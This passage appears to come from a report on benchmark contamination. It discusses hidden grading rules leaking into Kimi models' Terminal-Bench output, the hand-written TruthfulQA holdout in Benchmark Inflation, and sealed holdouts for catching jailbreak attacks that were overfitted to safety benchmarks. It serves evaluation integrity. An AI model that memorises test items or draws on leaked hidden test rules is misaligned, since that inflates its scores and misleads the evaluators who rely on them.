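ERNIE fell from first place to last. The adjusted scores are rough because a model might have solved some leaked items anyway and might have memorised others without reproducing them.

Hidden grading rules can leak too. On 9 of 63 tasks from the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output while solving the task included rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. The older Kimi K3's output did so on one task.

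None of the 20 benchmarks measures safety, so these rates can't be applied directly to harmful requests. An evaluator who suspects that a model has memorised a safety benchmark can check by testing the model on new requests.

### Building a holdout after the fact

When a benchmark's creators kept nothing back, someone else can try to write the missing holdout later. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, did this for part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They wrote new questions by hand, basing each on a randomly chosen original, and then checked whether the two sets were similar enough to compare:

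- Three models whose training data ended before TruthfulQA's release scored about the same on both sets.
- A language model trained to tell the sets apart was right 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.
- A measure of similarity in meaning found no significant difference between the sets.
- People who saw two original questions and one new one picked out the new one 31% of the time, when guessing would give 33%.

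They then tested 20 contemporary models, some of which scored as much as 16 points lower on the new questions. The drop was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. Because the three models that couldn't have trained on TruthfulQA did about equally well on both sets, Haimes and colleagues attribute the drop to the public availability of the original questions. The drop could come from contamination, from developers tuning their models on the benchmark, or from both.

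It is clearer that scores dropped than by how much. For two of those three models, the difference in difficulty had a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, so the new questions could be several points harder without anyone noticing. The 16-point drop is also probably an overestimate, because it is the largest of 20 measured drops and random error tends to inflate the largest.

The method is laborious and doesn't always work. Haimes and colleagues covered only one category of TruthfulQA, and only the questions that its creators hadn't filtered by testing them on GPT-3. They couldn't recreate the filtered questions because the version of GPT-3 used is no longer available. This would be a serious obstacle for many jailbreak benchmarks, because their creators often select requests that certain models answered. Haimes and colleagues also applied their checks to GSM1k, another team's replica of a mathematics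 benchmark, and found evidence that it differed from the original.

For a safety benchmark, an evaluator could use the same approach to look for overfitted attacks as well as contaminated models. An attack finalized before the benchmark existed should succeed about equally often on the old and new requests. If attacks tuned on the benchmark do much worse on the new requests, the tuning probably inflated their scores. With 300 independent requests in each set and a true success rate of 30%, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 3.7 points, so a 10-point drop would be unlikely to occur by chance. With 100 requests in each set, the standard error is 6.5 points, and a drop of that size could more easily be chance.

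Writing extra requests at the start and sealing a random part of them is much easier than creating a matching holdout later. A random split makes the two parts comparable on average, so nobody has to prove years later that they could have come from the same source.
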